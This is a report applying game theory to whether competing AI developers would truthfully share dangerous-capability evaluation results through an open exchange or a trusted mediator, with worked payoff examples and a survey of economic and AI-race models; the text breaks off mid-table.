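# A trusted mediator for pooling dangerous-capability evaluation results among AI developers

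## Dangerous-capability results and the game theory needed to study sharing them

Companies that develop large AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Developers run most of these tests themselves and decide how much of the results to share beyond what the law or their own published policies require. Competitors run similar tests on similar models but learn of each other's results late or not at all.

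One way to change this would be a pooling body, an organisation that collects private results from several developers and advises each of them on what to do. Microsoft called for something similar in its December 2026 policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, which urged governments to set up secure channels for sharing near misses and warning signals under legal or institutional protection. But the developers compete, and a report to a common body can affect a competitor's decisions, so whether they would report truthfully depends on their incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, has tools for analysing those incentives, but they are useful only to someone with a fair idea of what the developers know.

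### What an evaluation measures

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe what they tested and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science background make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with such potential.

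No single test settles either question, so Anthropic combined several. Specialists in biology and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then scored how much it had added, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, which corresponds to saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

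Other tests run automatically. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires ten out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this last test is very informative about real biology and plans to drop it.

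Anthropic concluded that it should keep treating its models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It cited the model's poor strategic judgment and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch, and said it was somewhat uncertain of the verdict.

Getting from scores to a verdict therefore takes judgment, as outsiders have noticed. Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again found that the model did not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the model's system card, quotes the evidence. Graders estimated that the participants' work in one exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model, but no submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that nobody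 outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed it.

The clearest recent case of a result that went the other way is in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which OpenAI says a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level in a coming model, a day after reaching that conclusion. The system card that OpenAI (2026) published at the launch of that model, GPT-6 Astra, describes it as the company's first to reach Critical.

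This report sorts results into alarms and clear results. An alarm is a result in which the developer found a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. A clear result is one in which it did not, as with Anthropic and CB-2. These categories keep what a competitor would most want to know, but they leave out a lot of detail. For example, a model that its developer treats as dangerous "conservatively" doesn't fit neatly into either.

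### What developers publish and what they keep

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and, separately, a periodic risk report covering all its models. Competitors can read these, so they eventually learn the developer's conclusions about a released model's dangerous capabilities and many of the scores behind them.

Results can take weeks to become public, though. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and dated its observations September 23. The public saw them almost seven weeks later, on November 9, the day of the launch. In a report published a few days before the launch, METR had referred to the same version of the model only as "Model 3 Early". That is a long delay for a competitor that has to decide about its own release in the meantime.

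Some models have no system card because they are never released. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of them, Model 2, appeared to be stronger than anything Anthropic was selling at the time, and its staff used it heavily. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published with redactions.

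Outside evaluators see more than the public does. For its assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR drafted the public summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it read a version with five passages that the public version lacks. METR asked the company more than two dozen further questions during that review.

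The widest such exercise took place in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms. Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could withdraw without an announcement at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR also took care not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR therefore held private information from four rivals, while each rival learned only what the other three had agreed to release.

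Independent testing fills some of the gap, but it measures how well a model's safeguards hold rather than the model's underlying knowledge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases. On its biological-misuse test, a single attempt to get around the safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A developer can measure its model's underlying knowledge far more easily than an outsider can, because it has versions of the model without the safeguards.

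### Why a rival's result is informative

If every model were a law unto itself, a developer would have only commercial reasons to care what its competitor's tests had found. But leading developers train similar kinds of systems on overlapping data, and their capabilities tend to arrive close together. Anthropic considered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so dangerous in cybersecurity that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, relays a point that sceptics had made: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics meant this as a reason to calm down. It also supports a less calming thought, which is that Anthropic's finding about its own model was, to a fair approximation, a finding about OpenAI's. (This is one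 comparison on benchmarks, and two models with equal scores can still differ in what a skilled attacker gets out of them.)

A second reason is that a clear result can mean either that the capability is absent or that the testers failed to bring it out. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found that the model's refusals lowered its scores on several biological tasks, so it took those scores from an earlier version without the safeguards. A developer that skipped this step might have gotten falsely reassuring scores. If it then learned that a competitor with a similar model and a slightly different procedure had found something dangerous, it would have good reason to doubt its own clear result and test again before release. Likewise, a clear result from the competitor would offer some reassurance.

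### The vocabulary of games with private information

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. It depends on what all the players do, which separates a game from an ordinary decision.

The players are two developers, and each privately knows the result of its own evaluation, either alarm or clear. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. Before the results come in, the developers share a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of types. A game in which each player knows its own type and has only probabilities for the others' is a Bayesian game.

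Since a player does not know in advance which type it will have, a full plan has to cover all of them: "ship if clear, wait if alarm", for instance. Such a plan is a strategy. Two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if neither player, whatever its type, could expect to do better by switching to another action while the rival keeps to its strategy. "Expect" has its usual meaning of a probability-weighted average. In symbols, developer *i* with type *t<sub>i</sub>* picks the action *a<sub>i</sub>* that makes this sum as large as possible:

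Σ p(*t<sub>j</sub>* | *t<sub>i</sub>*) × u<sub>i</sub>(*a<sub>i</sub>*, s<sub>j</sub>(*t<sub>j</sub>*), *t<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>j</sub>*)

The sum runs over the rival's possible types *t<sub>j</sub>*. The first factor is the probability of that type given one's own, s<sub>j</sub>(*t<sub>j</sub>*) is what the rival does when it has that type, and u<sub>i</sub> is the resulting payoff. In an equilibrium, no player has a reason to change its behaviour on its own, but the outcome need not be good for any of them.

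Cheap talk is the simplest way to add communication to a game. Players exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs, commit the sender to anything or prove what they claim. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) uses the term cheap-talk extension for a game in which the players first exchange such messages and then play the original game. A mediator is a further party that receives a private report from each player, applies a rule that everyone knows in advance, and sends each player a private recommendation. Players can lie to the mediator and ignore its recommendations. The rule is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by misreporting, disobeying or both. A pooling body for evaluation results would be a mediator in this sense.

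### Two developers, two results

The smallest example that captures the problem has two developers, A and B. Each has tested its model and holds a result, which is equally likely to be an alarm or clear, independently of the other's. Each then ships its model or waits. A developer that waits gets 0. A developer that ships gets 3 if neither result is an alarm, −3 if one is, and −8 if both are. It also gains a market advantage, *m*, if its rival waits. With *m* = 1, the payoffs to one developer are as follows.

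| Alarms among the two results | It ships, rival ships | It ships, rival waits | It waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| One | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Two | −8 | −7 | 0 |

In the example, an alarm lowers a developer's payoff from shipping whether it comes from the developer's own evaluation or a rival's. This reflects the idea that a rival's result is evidence about the developer's own model.

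Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers are illustrative values chosen to keep the arithmetic short. They are meant to put the outcomes in the right order: shipping is worthwhile if both tests came out clear, harmful if one did not, and much worse if neither did, and it is always slightly better when the competitor stays out of the market.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the two results are independent. Similar models under similar tests should tend to produce similar results, so a real developer with an alarm would suspect that its rival had one too. In the example, A learns nothing about B's result from its own. The example also takes each test result as given, although real developers can test badly or decide not to test.

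The choice between shipping and waiting is also too simple. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms, Fable for everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos for organisations that have applied for access. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards after a launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. OpenAI was alarmed about Astra and slowed its release, but still released it. A developer that holds a model back from the public may still use it heavily in-house, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so waiting is less safe than a payoff of 0 suggests.

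The game's most consequential omission is that only the two developers have payoffs. A developer's loss of 3 can include lawsuits, lost reputation and whatever concern its leaders have for the public, but the people who might suffer from a misused model are not players. An arrangement that suits both developers could still be bad for those people.

### What happens without communication

A developer with an alarm waits, whatever it believes about its rival. Waiting has a payoff of 0. Shipping yields −2 or −7 with equal probability, an average of −4.5, even if the rival is certain to wait, and the average is lower if the rival might ship.

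A developer with a clear result can infer that a rival with an alarm will wait. Half the time, the rival has an alarm and waits, so shipping yields −3 + 1 = −2. The other half of the time, both results are clear, and shipping yields 3 if the rival ships or 4 if it waits. Shipping therefore yields at least (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 on average, which is better than waiting. So each developer ships if its result is clear and waits if it has an alarm. This is the game's only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and in it a developer with a clear result has an expected payoff of exactly 0.5.

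| A's result | B's result | Probability | A | B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 1/4 | ships | ships | 3 | 3 |
| Clear | Alarm | 1/4 | ships | waits | −2 | 0 |
| Alarm | Clear | 1/4 | waits | ships | 0 | −2 |
| Alarm | Alarm | 1/4 | waits | waits | 0 | 0 |

Before the results are in, each developer expects (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25.

The damage happens in the two middle rows, which come up half the time. In each, the developer with the clear result ships at a loss of 2. That developer made no mistake given what it knew, but its rival had no way to share the fact that would have stopped it from shipping.

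The market advantage has a larger part in this than its size suggests. For other modest values of *m*, a developer with a clear result expects (3 + (−3 + *m*))/2 from shipping, which comes to *m*/2. The possible gain of 3 and the possible loss of 3 cancel, and what tips the decision towards shipping is the chance of having the market to itself. (The exact cancellation is an accident of the numbers.)

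Suppose that both developers could see both results. If both results were clear, they would both ship and get 3 each. If either result was an alarm, they would both wait, since shipping would bring at most −2. Each developer would then expect 0.75 overall, three times what it expects without sharing. Talking to each other may not be enough to secure this gain, because a developer that ships gets *m* more when its rival waits, and it could make its rival wait by sending an unverified message about an alarm.

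## Why rivals have reason to misreport in an open exchange

When a developer announces an alarm, its competitors learn that a method they may share can produce a dangerous model. They can also guess that the developer is making progress, since stronger models set off more alarms, and they may expect it to have trouble with regulators and customers. Competitors could react differently to each of these, and a developer that foresees their reactions has a reason to distort its report.

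### What an alarm gives away

Pooling is worthwhile because it brings news about a shared method, but that news also tempts a developer to send a false alarm, reporting an alarm when its true result is clear. A competitor that believes the alarm will spend time testing again or adding safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. So a developer can gain by causing a competitor's delay.

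News about progress creates the opposite incentive. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a public warning reaches the defenders who can fix the problem, but also a competitor that wants to know whether it is falling behind. When Anthropic publicised the dangers of Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding can't show that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but gives a clearer example from mathematics. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A developer that expects this kind of response has a reason to conceal an alarm by reporting a clear result.

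If some competitors would give up rather than try to catch up, a developer would want to look further ahead than it is. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not already revealed one and research is costly. The cost presumably matters because a firm that pays nothing to stay in the race has no reason to leave it.

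Legal and reputational risks also give developers reason to conceal results. Customers might leave after an alarming result, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use a document showing what the developer knew and when. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on government AI safety institutes, warns that companies may withhold information they are not legally required to share if an institute mishandles what it receives or shares it too widely. The paper focuses mainly on intellectual property, but sharing with a direct competitor is riskier than sharing with a government institute, whether the concern is intellectual property, litigation or reputation.

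### The open exchange in the running example

In an open exchange, developers A and B announce their results to each other at the same time and then decide whether to ship. The announcements are cheap talk. We first assume that B is honest and believes whatever A announces.

If A has a clear result and reports it truthfully, there is an even chance that B also announces a clear result, in which case both ship and A gets 3. Otherwise B announces an alarm, both wait, and A gets 0. A's expected payoff is 1.5, three times the 0.5 it could expect without communication.

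Now suppose A sends a false alarm. B then thinks there is at least one alarm and that shipping would bring it −2 at best, so it waits whatever its own result. A hears B's truthful announcement. If B's result is clear, A knows that both results are clear and gets 3 + 1 = 4 by shipping alone.

| B's true result | A reports truthfully | A sends a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Both ship, A gets 3 | B waits, A ships and gets 4 |
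| Alarm | Both wait, A gets 0 | Both wait, A gets 0 |
| A's average | 1.5 | 2 |

With a general market advantage *m*, the false alarm yields (3 + *m*)/2, which beats honesty by *m*/2. A developer therefore gains by lying for any positive *m*, as long as a real alarm would stop both developers. This condition holds up to *m* = 3. Beyond that, a developer would gain by shipping alone even after a genuine alarm, and the announcements would no longer determine who waits. B loses more than A gains. B waits despite a clear result and gets 0 instead of 3, so the pair gets 4 in total instead of the 6 that honesty would have brought.

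A has little to lose by lying because it will still hear B's announcement, which is already on its way when A speaks. An intermediary could change that by making what A learns depend on what A reports.

A developer with an alarm has no comparable incentive to misreport, because it will wait and get 0 whatever it announces. If it conceals the alarm, a competitor with a clear result will ship and lose 2, but its own payoff won't change. Any small loss from reporting an alarm would therefore be enough to make it conceal one.

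B can make the same calculation as A. If both developers have clear results, both send false alarms and each believes the other, both wait and get nothing. More plausibly, each discounts what it hears, and in this example the announcements then have no value. Let *p* be the probability that B gives to A's result being clear. If B's own result is clear, shipping yields at least 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 2/5. B would therefore wait after hearing an alarm only if alarms came mostly from developers with real ones. But if announcing an alarm made competitors wait, every developer with a clear result would want to announce one. Once they all do, at least half of the developers announcing an alarm have clear results, which is above the 2/5 threshold. B ignores the announcement and ships, and the expected payoff for a developer with a clear result is back to 0.5.

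The example assumes that the two results are independent, but the incentive to lie is stronger if they are positively correlated. Let *r* be the probability that B's result is clear when A's is. Honesty then yields 3*r* and a false alarm yields (3 + *m*)*r*, so A gains *rm* by lying. With *m* = 1, the gain is 0.5 for independent results and 0.8 if similar models make *r* equal to 0.8. The similarity that makes a competitor's result useful therefore also increases the gain from lying. This effect has a limit, because if results almost always agreed, a developer with a clear result would be suspicious of a competitor's alarm and would have little to learn from an exchange.

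### What economists found about rivals that share information

Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem since the 1980s, typically in an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, where each firm has private information about demand or its own costs. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models firms that each observe a private signal about demand, decide how much of it to reveal and then choose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, no firm shares anything. Roughly speaking, a firm that expects strong demand does better if its competitors are unaware of it and don't raise their output too.

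The finding depends on how firms compete, what their costs are and how sharing is arranged. Vives had shown in 1984 that two firms selling substitutes do better to keep demand information private if they compete by choosing quantities, but to share it if they compete by setting prices. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, considered an arrangement in which a firm receives information only if it contributes. If production costs rise steeply enough with output, firms prefer this arrangement to secrecy, and it is an equilibrium. Raith later built a model that includes virtually all the earlier ones as special cases. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993), a few simple principles explain results that had looked inconclusive.

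In these models, a firm can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) observes that most papers on private costs also have firms decide whether to share before they know what they will have to report. Both assumptions suit a trade association that collects audited sales figures from members who signed up years ago. They suit a developer with new test scores much less well, because the developer already knows what it would be disclosing and outsiders would struggle to check it.

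Ziv dropped the assumption of truthful sharing in 1993. In Ziv's model, two firms each have a private production cost and can announce it to each other before choosing their output. The firms would be willing to share their costs if the costs were verifiable. Without verification, Goltsman and Pavlov explain, if firms believed each other, each would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost was. Its competitor would then expect it to produce a lot, and would cut output to avoid flooding the market.

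Goltsman and Pavlov give an example of how much a firm can gain by lying. The market price is 3 minus total output, and each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2. Suppose neither firm can make more than 0.8 units. Two high-cost firms that are honest each make 1/3 of a unit and earn about 0.11. If one of them claims to have low costs, the other cuts its output to 0.1, and the liar makes 0.45 and earns about 0.20.

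Ziv's remedy was to make the announcements expensive. A firm backs its claim by visibly wasting money, which economists call money burning, and it must burn more to claim a lower cost. A firm with truly low costs sells more, so it gains more from a cautious competitor and can afford to burn more. This makes the announcements credible, but Ziv found that the waste sometimes exceeds the benefits of sharing. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent might be a rule that whoever reports an alarm must hold back its own model for a fixed period. In the running example, a developer with a real alarm would lose nothing, since it was going to wait anyway, and a false alarm would no longer bring any profit. But somebody would have to enforce the pause, and an exchange of announcements includes no enforcer.

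The firms in Ziv's model exaggerate their strength and the developers in the running example exaggerate danger, in both cases to make a competitor do less. Goltsman and Pavlov also prove that unverified announcements cannot convey anything about costs when the firms' costs are independent, every type of firm finds it worthwhile to produce, and demand has a particular linear form. If any of these conditions fails, some informative talk may be possible. Economic theory therefore does not rule out every open exchange, but it gives no general reason to trust one.

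### What the AI race models add

A separate group of models concerns whether knowing more about competitors makes a technology race safer. The earliest is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A further number, *e*, measures enmity. At 0, a team does not mind losing to another team, and at 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

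In the two-team equilibrium, both teams choose a safety level of μ/(2*e*) if neither knows either team's capability. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*e* + 1). If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. All these levels are capped at 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two pairs of values.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
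|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams know neither their own capability nor their competitor's. The rows differ on whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or to know their competitor's as well. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the danger comes from races between two weak teams. A leader that can also see its competitor's capability cuts corners if the competitor is close behind.

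*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best score is certain to win. In its model, two states compete and the outcome depends partly on luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and the earlier model is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces risk because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

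Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases as illustrations, including one large misstatement of a lead. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of them. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, built five more by 1990, and set off no race with its rivals. Each case has other possible explanations, but they suggest that claiming a lead can provoke the competitor it was meant to impress.

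Both of these models take what each developer knows as given, and neither lets developers choose what to reveal. They therefore address whether truthful pooling would be beneficial, not whether developers would report truthfully. An alarming result also gives information about capability, so in a close and decisive race even an honest exchange could lead developers to take more risk.

Two models from 2026 are closer to the developers' situation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is in a middle range, the firms can keep each other to a safe pace, because each will start racing if it sees the other do so. But each sees the other's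 capabilities only on deployment, after a lag, so a firm that cheats can race undetected until then and keep its lead afterwards. For instance, if safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains about two and a half months' worth of full-speed progress. The firms can sustain a safe pace only if the lag is short enough, and racing remains an equilibrium however short it is.

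Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The commitment is essential because a firm that was secretly racing would want to write its competitor a misleadingly reassuring progress report. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms get delayed signals that a rival has stopped. The model has an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, so neither ever receives such a signal.

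In Ding's model, a laboratory privately learns how advanced it is and whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard, then chooses whether to publish that evidence. If it does, defenders reduce the risk of an accident, which benefits the laboratory too. A competitor then decides whether to speed up its research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a competitor speeds up, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical cases, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others, and 61% of the warnings lead the competitor to speed up. When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders that the competitor cannot observe, the share of warnings that lead the competitor to speed up falls to about 8%.

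Laboratories in this model cannot fabricate a hazard, so the model does not cover false alarms. It shows that laboratories may withhold dangerous results even when they have proof of the danger.

### When developers would overstate danger and when they would understate it

Developers in the running example invent alarms because an alarm makes a competitor wait, while developers in Ding's model hide them because an alarm can make a competitor hurry. The results differ partly because the models allow different actions. The competitor in the running example can only ship or wait, and the one in Ding's model can only speed up or keep to its schedule, whereas a real developer could do any of these things.

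Ding's competitor weighs the hazard against the sender's possible lead. It speeds up only if it thinks the sender is sufficiently likely to be advanced, and the required probability rises with the risk that a confirmed hazard adds to rushing. In the numerical example, this added risk is set at 3 and the required probability is 60%. Because 70% of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, the competitor sometimes speeds up. If the added risk were 5, the required probability would be 80%, and the competitor would never speed up. A developer therefore has less reason to conceal a dangerous finding when its competitors worry that their own models are dangerous, and more reason to invent one if those competitors might also pause.

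Whether a developer gains by hiding its progress also depends on the size of its lead. Ding assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If it can't, news of progress discourages it, and the developer gains by looking advanced. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, where unsafe choices brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback for the winner. Falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe choice. Volunteers in a stylised game differ considerably from a company's board, but the result suggests that a developer that falls behind will try to catch up rather than give up, which gives the leader more reason to conceal its progress than to exaggerate it.

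A developer might also want its competitor to ship first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer whose evaluation raised an alarm could then gain by reporting a clear result and learning from what happened when its competitor shipped. In the running example, it has no such motive because waiting earns it 0 whatever its competitor does.

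If the market is large enough, a warning may not change any developer's behaviour. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence and identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though success has negative expected value for them. A firm in that position would probably release its model despite a warning, true or false, so a rival would gain little by raising a false alarm.

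The evidence that real developers conceal results seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they send false alarms, because the leading companies are close together and respond quickly to each other's progress. But the same company can have both motives. If a developer in the running example loses less than *m*/2 by reporting an alarm, it would send a false alarm when its result was clear and conceal a real one. A recipient could not correct its reports by assuming that developers always overstate the danger or always understate it.

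## How a mediator can make honest reporting pay

A developer that sends a false alarm in an open exchange still hears its rival's announcement, so it loses nothing by lying. If the developers instead report separately to a mediator and hear only its advice, what each one learns can depend on what it reported. The mediator can then ensure that a developer is worse off if it lies, without imposing fines or checking test scores.

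The theory goes back to a question the economist Leonid Hurwicz raised in 1972 about people's incentives to communicate what they know. Myerson explains in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), that a mediator's plan must give everyone an incentive to report honestly and to follow the mediator's recommendation. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Myerson published the general version in 1982. Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, developed the concept now called communication equilibrium.

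### A rule for two developers

The mediator commits to its rule before the developers learn their results. For every pair of reports, the rule gives a probability for each pair of actions. The mediator draws one pair using those probabilities and tells each developer only its own action. The mediator knows only what the developers report and cannot force them to do anything.

The obvious rule for developers A and B is that both ship if both report clear, and otherwise both wait. The rule is deterministic, so every probability is 0 or 1. A developer that reports clear can infer its rival's report, because it is told to ship if the rival also reported clear and to wait if not. A developer that reports an alarm is told to wait whatever its rival reported, so it learns nothing about that report.

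Suppose A has a clear result and a market advantage *m* of 1, and B is honest and follows the advice. If A is honest too, it gets 1.5 on average, the same as it would get by being honest in the open exchange.

If A sends a false alarm, the mediator tells both developers to wait. B waits, and A can ship alone, but without knowing B's result. Half the time B's result is clear and A gets 4, and half the time it is an alarm and A gets −2, for an average of 1. A therefore does better by reporting honestly.

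In the open exchange, the same lie yields 2. The difference is the value of knowing when to stop. An informed liar avoids shipping when B has an alarm, which saves it 3 − *m* half the time, or 1 on average when *m* is 1. The gain from having the market to itself is only *m*/2, or 0.5. (This depends on the reports being separate. If A found out what B had reported before making its own report, it would be back in the open exchange. Myerson makes the same point about bargaining, where a trader who knows the other's report can have more reason to lie.)

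Before the results come in, each developer's expected payoff under this rule is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, up from 0.25 without communication. No rule could give the pair more than 1.5 in total, even if the mediator could read the test results itself, because their payoffs add up to at most 6 when both results are clear and at most 0 otherwise.

### Lying and disobeying together

A rule that deters lying alone and disobedience alone may still fail to deter a developer from doing both. The table shows A's expected payoff for each of its options when A has a clear result and B is honest and obedient.

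| What A reports | What A then does | Payoff | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Follows the advice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clear | Ships whatever the advice | *m*/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clear | Waits whatever the advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | Does the opposite of the advice | (*m* − 3)/2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Alarm | Waits, as advised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | Ships despite the advice | *m* | 1 | 2 |

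When *m* is 2, A loses if it lies and then obeys the mediator, because it stays out of a market it could have entered. It also loses if it reports honestly and then ships regardless, which yields 1 instead of 1.5. But if it sends a false alarm and then ships, which game theorists call a double deviation, it gets 2. The lie keeps B out of the market, and A then takes advantage of B's absence.

The double deviation, lying to the mediator and then ignoring its advice, yields exactly *m*, so the rule fails once *m* exceeds 1.5. Above that value, a developer with a clear result would rather ship alone without knowing whether it is safe than ship alongside its rival only when it is safe. Checking separately that developers would not lie and that they would not ignore the advice is therefore not enough to show that the rule works.

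The limit of 1.5 depends on the two results being independent. Let *r* again be the probability that B's result is clear when A's is. Honesty yields 3*r*, and the double deviation, a false alarm followed by shipping, yields *r*(3 + *m*) + (1 − *r*)(*m* − 3) = 6*r* − 3 + *m*. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if *m* is at most 3(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, as it might be for similar models, the limit falls to 0.6, and the rule fails even at *m* = 1, where honesty yields 2.4 and the double deviation 2.8. The limit falls because a developer that can guess its rival's result from its own loses little by not hearing it.

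The mediator can reward honesty only with information, and that information is worth less to a liar the more alike the models are. This is a serious problem for pooling, because the similarity of leading models also makes pooling worthwhile.

### The general condition

Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, put the definition of a communication equilibrium into a single inequality. For two developers, it is:

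Σ p(*t<sub>j</sub>* | *t<sub>i</sub>*) × π(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>* | *t<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>j</sub>*) × u<sub>i</sub>(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*, *t<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>j</sub>*)

≥ Σ p(*t<sub>j</sub>* | *t<sub>i</sub>*) × π(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>* | *t<sub>i</sub>′*, *t<sub>j</sub>*) × u<sub>i</sub>(δ(*a<sub>i</sub>*), *a<sub>j</sub>*, *t<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>j</sub>*)

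Both sums run over the rival's possible types and all pairs of recommendations. The upper line is what developer *i* expects to get if it reports honestly and follows its recommendation, and the lower line is what it expects to get from a particular deviation.

| Symbol | Meaning | When A sends a false alarm and ships |
|---|---|---|
| *t<sub>i</sub>* | The developer's true type | Clear |
| *t<sub>i</sub>′* | The type it reports | Alarm |
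| *t<sub>j</sub>* | The rival's type, honestly reported | Clear or alarm |
| p(*t<sub>j</sub>* \| *t<sub>i</sub>*) | Probability of the rival's type, given one's own | 1/2 for each |
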